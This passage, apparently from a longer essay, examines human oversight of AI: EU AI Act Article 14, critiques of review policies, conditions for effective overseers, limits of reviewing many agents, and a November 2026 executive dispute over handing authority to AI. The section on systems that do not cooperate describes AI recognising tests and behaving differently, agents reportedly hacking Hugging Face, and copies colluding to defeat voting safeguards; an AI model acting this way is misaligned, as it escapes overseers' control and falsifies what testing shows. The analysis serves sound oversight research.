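The earlier authors anticipated several of today's problems. The Boden working party worried about programs that react to one another, and Gaube and colleagues list dependencies between AI agents among the main difficulties of oversight. Billings feared that pilots would consent out of habit, as users of AI agents now do. Ken Frith asked in 2000 how anyone could vouch for something that can change itself, and AI companies now use their models to write much of the code for the next ones.

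Other expectations failed. Group Captain Miller argued that humans should be in command because computers could not match their ingenuity in unexpected situations, which is no longer safe to assume. J. Robert Taylor thought that a few hundred rules were the most anyone could manage. Developers have since gone far past that limit by letting systems learn instead of writing rules, but they cannot inspect the billions of resulting weights one by one, so the checking problem that worried Taylor is now more serious.

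### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and border control, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, developers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article lists five things that overseers must be able to do, and each has a counterpart in the earlier work.

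| What overseers must be able to do | Closest earlier idea | Difficulty the earlier work exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | The proposal at Vienna in 1992 that expert systems describe the limits of their knowledge | Designers can describe only the limits they know about |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Skitka's training about the bias | Trained people followed fewer false instructions but missed just as many unreported events |
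| Interpret the output correctly | Fox's list of options, data and assumptions | A fact missing from the program is missing from the display too |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Billings's demand for authority that pilots can use | The crew at Warsaw had no control that would open the spoilers |
| Stop the system in a safe state | The shutdown of a reactor | An aircraft in flight has no safe state to stop in |

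The second requirement is the weakest. The students in Skitka's study followed most of their aid's false instructions although they knew the aid could be wrong. Being aware of a bias is easier than resisting it. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate. If each person wrongly accepts 1 false match in 10, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 1 in 100. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will probably make many of the same mistakes. Skitka's pairs did no better than single people, but those pairs worked together, and separate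 checks may work better.

None of this is in force yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

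The regulation cites missing technical standards, which would tell developers how to comply, as one reason for the delay. Legislators had specified what overseers must be able to do before engineers had agreed on how to demonstrate those abilities. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated.

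The same regulation gives expert systems their own code in the list of technologies that official assessors may be authorised to examine, so the programs of the 1980s would fall under the same law. It also narrows the definition of a safety component to systems that their providers intend to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and excludes those meant solely for "user assistance". Rushby's doubt about decision aids applies here too. A diagnostic program might escape the definition because its provider describes it as an assistant, even if operators always follow its recommendations.

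### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that they assumed, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green also argued that requiring human oversight can make a faulty algorithm acceptable to the public and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

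Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefits agency buys a program to judge 10,000 claims, and the program gets 500 wrong. Officials review its decisions and correct 100 of the errors, leaving 400. If officials working without the program would have made only 300 errors, claimants are now worse off despite the review. The agency might not have been allowed to use the program without a promise of human review, so whether oversight reduces harm depends on what the agency would have done without it. Claimants are better off with the program and its reviewers if the officials alone would have made 600 errors.

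Green proposes replacing human oversight with *institutional* oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine and reject the plan. This resembles the control through design that the Boden working party favoured, but it also requires evidence about the reviewers and gives a say to people such as the welfare claimant, who had none in the working party's example.

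The AI Act partly addresses Green's criticism, because it uses human oversight to guard against risks that remain after developers have met the Act's other requirements. But an agency could still formally comply with Article 14 by using a reviewer who has a few seconds for each case.

### What an effective overseer needs

In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met, which Faas and colleagues summarise. The overseer needs *causal power*, the means to intervene; *epistemic access*, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it; *self-control*, which fatigue or alcohol can take away; and *fitting intentions*, the motivation to do the job properly.

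The controller at Überlingen had the means to separate the aircraft and presumably wanted to, but he lacked epistemic access because he did not know what TCAS had advised. Billings had already distinguished a pilot's authority from the information needed to use it. Motivation was less prominent in his account, probably because pilots share their passengers' danger, unlike someone who reviews hundreds of automated decisions about strangers.

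An investigator can use these conditions to explain why oversight failed, but not to determine how often it succeeds. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which researchers can measure. They distinguish three ways to do this. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, a person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. *Synergy* is the most demanding, because the person has to correct the system's errors and leave its good answers alone well enough that the two together do better than either would alone.

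Skitka's figures show how hard synergy is to achieve. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events, but the aid was right on 88. A machine that carried out the aid's instructions would therefore have done almost as well as the aid and a student together.

Gaube and colleagues also propose several layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct an error in one patient's report, a developer might notice that a model's accuracy has been falling for weeks, and a hospital compliance officer might order the developer to retrain it. Some harms are visible only from the higher layers. If a program rejects slightly too many applicants from one district, each rejection may look reasonable to the official who reviews it, and only someone who compares thousands of decisions will see the pattern. The proposal came out of a 2025 research seminar, and hospitals would still have to find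 out whether the people in each layer notice the problems they are meant to catch.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux object that researchers and lawyers use "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. They propose asking what happens if the person does nothing. Involvement is *constitutive* if the system cannot produce a decision without the person, and *corrective* if the system goes ahead by default but the person can stop or change the result. The same distinction separates level 5 of the Sheridan and Verplank scale, where the person must approve an action, from level 6, where the person can veto it.

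The distinction matters in European law. The EU's data protection rules restrict decisions "based solely on automated processing", which many lawyers read as requiring a gate. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 instead requires a person in a corrective position who is prepared and able to intervene. An official who has to sign every decision is a gate, even if she signs carelessly. If her employer also makes her the overseer, she has to watch for errors in a process that includes her own judgement. Baum and Laux think designers should treat this double role as a problem to solve.

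Disputes over human oversight of AI also concern whether a person's judgement is independent of the machine's. A radiologist who examines a scan and also receives a program's findings can compare those findings with their own reading. A surgeon who sees a patient's organs through a computer-generated overlay cannot easily use that view to check the overlay. Both might have the same right to overrule the system, but the surgeon would be much less able to catch its errors.

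People can exercise corrective control before the system makes a decision. A driver may confirm each lane change and override the car's choice of route, but have no time to interrupt its emergency braking. If the driver can adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes, Baum and Laux call this *anticipatory* control. It differs from ordinary design because the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits while it is in service. The welfare rules that the Boden working party worried about would meet this condition only if somebody kept reviewing them.

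### Leveson's approach applied to AI

Dobbe adopts Leveson's point that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, since harm can come from interactions between parts that each work correctly. Suppose a model predicts where crime will occur, and police send more patrols there. Arrests rise, partly because there are more patrols, and the arrests become training data for the next version. The model may predict arrests accurately each time and still direct more and more policing at the same streets. Testing the model alone would not reveal this hazard, because it comes from how the model and the police affect each other.

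In Leveson's approach, engineers first identify the states a system must never enter, then decide who or what will keep it out of them. A controller, whether human or machine, needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an adequate model of how it behaves. A human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

Dobbe applies this to a crash in Florida in May 2016, in which Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, drove into a truck crossing the road. Tesla emphasised that drivers had to stay engaged. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged that both drivers had made errors, but also found that the car's design allowed long periods of inattention and that its automation could not recognise a crossing truck. Brown could brake, so he had a way to act. Dobbe proposes preventing long inattention, and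 either making the car detect such predictable hazards or restricting the system to places where its errors can't endanger anyone.

The approach also applies to government. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and a risk-classification system helped select them. Dobbe finds that the system had a way to act, because it informed officials' decisions, but lacked the other three things a controller needs. It relied on illegitimate information, had no safeguards, and took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family. Such gaps are easier to find after a scandal than before one, but a hazard analysis would at least have required considering what happens to a wrongly accused family, which an accuracy test does not require.

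### Systems that outperform their supervisors

Much of the earlier case for human authority rested on the assumption that people would judge unusual situations better than the machine. That assumption is doubtful in a growing number of fields. Suppose that a machine answers yes-or-no questions and errs once in 1,000, while its supervisor errs once in 100, and that their errors are independent. In 100,000 cases they will disagree 1,098 times. The supervisor will be right in 99 of these disagreements and the machine in 999. If the supervisor's answer always prevails, the error rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

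On these figures, a right to override makes decisions worse unless supervisors know when to use it. A doctor should still overrule the machine because of a letter it wasn't given, but usually not because of a different impression alone. The figures strengthen Bainbridge's objection that human judgement is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting a better decision maker's answers, and they weaken the argument from foresight. They have little effect on the argument from answerability, since patients may want a doctor to answer for their treatment even if the doctor is less accurate.

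Some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) mentions a recent breakthrough by the AI company Anthropic on a "Holy Grail" mathematics problem. If an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, a small checking program can verify every step, and people only need to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. No such checker exists for a treatment plan or an economic policy. Supervisors will therefore keep more practical control in fields where someone can build a simple test.

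### One system in many fields

When millions of people use the same model for medicine, law and programming, nobody can list its uses or say how often each will arise. This makes it hard to write a safety case or choose test cases that match real use, and it makes the missing specification a bigger obstacle than it was for expert systems. A company can still restrict a model to one task and test it there, which is one reason to regulate particular uses as well as models.

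Supervision is weaker too, because few people have the skill Fox relied on in a supervisor across every field a general model covers. Shared design faults also become more dangerous, because one error can simultaneously reach every hospital that uses the model.

The breadth of general models weakens the old complaint about brittleness. Unlike a program with rules only about infections, a general model can consider whether a drug or a transfusion caused a patient's fever. It can still be wrong outside its training, but users can no longer assume that it will fail as abruptly as Mycin's descendants did.

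### Too many actions to review

Human reviewers of AI agents have the same difficulty with rare faults that software testers had. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which takes one consequential action a minute. Ten reviewers who need a minute for each action can check 600 of the 60,000 actions taken each hour, or 1 per cent. They will quickly notice a fault that affects 1 action in 100, because they will see about six examples in the first hour. But if 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, they will see one about every 17 hours, by which time the agents will have taken about 100 harmful actions.

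The argument for letting machines act without waiting for human approval was originally about emergencies lasting seconds. It now applies to ordinary work, because there is too much of it for people to approve every action. Baum and Laux suggest that anticipatory control may still work where agents are too fast, numerous or opaque for anyone to review what they do. People would set limits in advance, such as which files an agent may change or how much it may spend.

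But whoever writes the limits must foresee what could go wrong, and Rasmussen and Goodstein thought no designer could do that completely. They wanted an operator on site to handle the problems the designer hadn't foreseen. With thousands of agents, there may be no operator close enough to any of them to do this. That makes the incompleteness of design more important, while the traditional remedy becomes less practical. Automated monitors can check every action, but somebody still has to supervise them.

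### Systems that do not cooperate

Today's disputes differ most from those of the 1990s on the machine's behaviour towards its supervisors. The engine controller that Billings called "insubordinate" was following its design, and so was the autopilot that worked against the first officer at Nagoya. Engineers assumed that failures were accidents and would occur about as often in tests as in service. If a system can recognise a test and behave differently during it, handling 4,600 test demands without failure shows only how it behaves when it recognises a test.

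The concern has become practical. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports fears, following several incidents that summer, that AI will slip out of human control. In one incident, autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even if an agent has no plan to escape supervision, once it is operating in another company's computers, its supervisors may have no display that shows what it is doing and no control that stops it.

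The case for independent protection is stronger if an AI system might not cooperate with its overseers. Sizewell B's hard-wired backup did not depend on accurate reports from the main computer, and Article 14's "stop" button would likewise have to work through equipment that the AI system cannot alter. Safeguards that rely on what the system reports about itself become weaker, including Fox's display of reasons and Norman's autopilot that talks to the crew. The probability calculations behind voting also become less reliable, because three copies of a model might deliberately make the same mistake. The earlier engineers designed safeguards to contain faults, but safeguards against a capable system must also withstand a search for their weak points, which makes the problem closer to computer security than to reliability.

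### The November 2026 dispute

On 25 November 2026, Madison Mills of the news site Axios reported on a growing disagreement among AI executives. Some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, according to people familiar with discussions inside the company. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

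Executives elsewhere had already objected to the idea without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", Castro (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should surrender free will to AI, and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing,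 and pointed to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

Much of the dispute depends on a distinction Amodei drew between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The nuclear engineers who met in Vienna in 1988 had similarly distinguished a program's rank from whether it acts directly on the plant. A self-driving car doesn't need approval for each turn, but it remains subordinate as long as its passenger chooses the destination and a regulator can take it off the road.

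Delegating tasks to AI systems can still end in something close to government by them. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, and such an economy could begin as a series of delegated tasks. Formal authority over a system is also weak protection if people always accept what it proposes. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay presented as his personal view, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, argues that the question is how people can keep control of their institutions. In the lecture on which he based the essay, he said the industry expects a handover because "people share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). If people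 in the industry believe a handover is inevitable, they have little reason to build the controls that would prevent it.

Supporters of handing decisions to AI cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. The reliability argument supports them here. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident for every 100 million miles, so showing a lower rate with 99 per cent confidence would take about 460 million miles without a fatal accident. Ten thousand cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, could drive that far in eleven months, provided that software changes did not require starting the count again. Nobody can collect comparable evidence about AI governing a country, because there are few countries, no agreed definition of a failure, and no safe way to repeat the trial.

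According to Mills, Amodei said in February 2026 that society would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical" cases. The engineers of the 1990s usually demanded the strongest evidence in those cases. The two positions can be compatible. Auto-GCAS takes over in a life-critical emergency, but it does one simple thing that engineers can test and that the pilot has no time to do. Most cancer treatment, by contrast, leaves time for a doctor's approval. If the machine is much more accurate than the doctor, the doctor's right to refuse may still lead to deaths, and anyone who wants to keep that right must think it worth that risk.

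Amodei has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. Hawkins made the same point about competitors in 1989, but also agreed with the Boden working party that such weapons were especially dangerous, partly because nobody could test them realistically before a war.

Castro suggests that the executives may be closer in practice than they sound, and their stated positions on government are nearly the same. Amodei wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Showing that the machine is more accurate cannot refute this position, which is one answer to the question Fox left open of whether people are entitled to human authority however good the machine becomes.

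The executives' general statements settle much less about AI systems that build their successors. Amodei wrote that "we don't expect it to be safe" for Claude to do this fully autonomously, but, as The Straits Times noted, he did not say where the line should be. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Engineers hold a right of approval if they examine each change before accepting it, but if they accept most changes because the tests pass, the arrangement is close to full automation.

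A company could test how well its engineers oversee code by planting known faults in it and counting how many they catch. Wang's and Altman's companies could do the same. Until they publish such figures, the public learns as little from the phrase "human control" as from the definition of human-centred automation that everyone could accept in the 1990s. The phrase leaves out who prevails in a disagreement and how often that person notices a reason to disagree.
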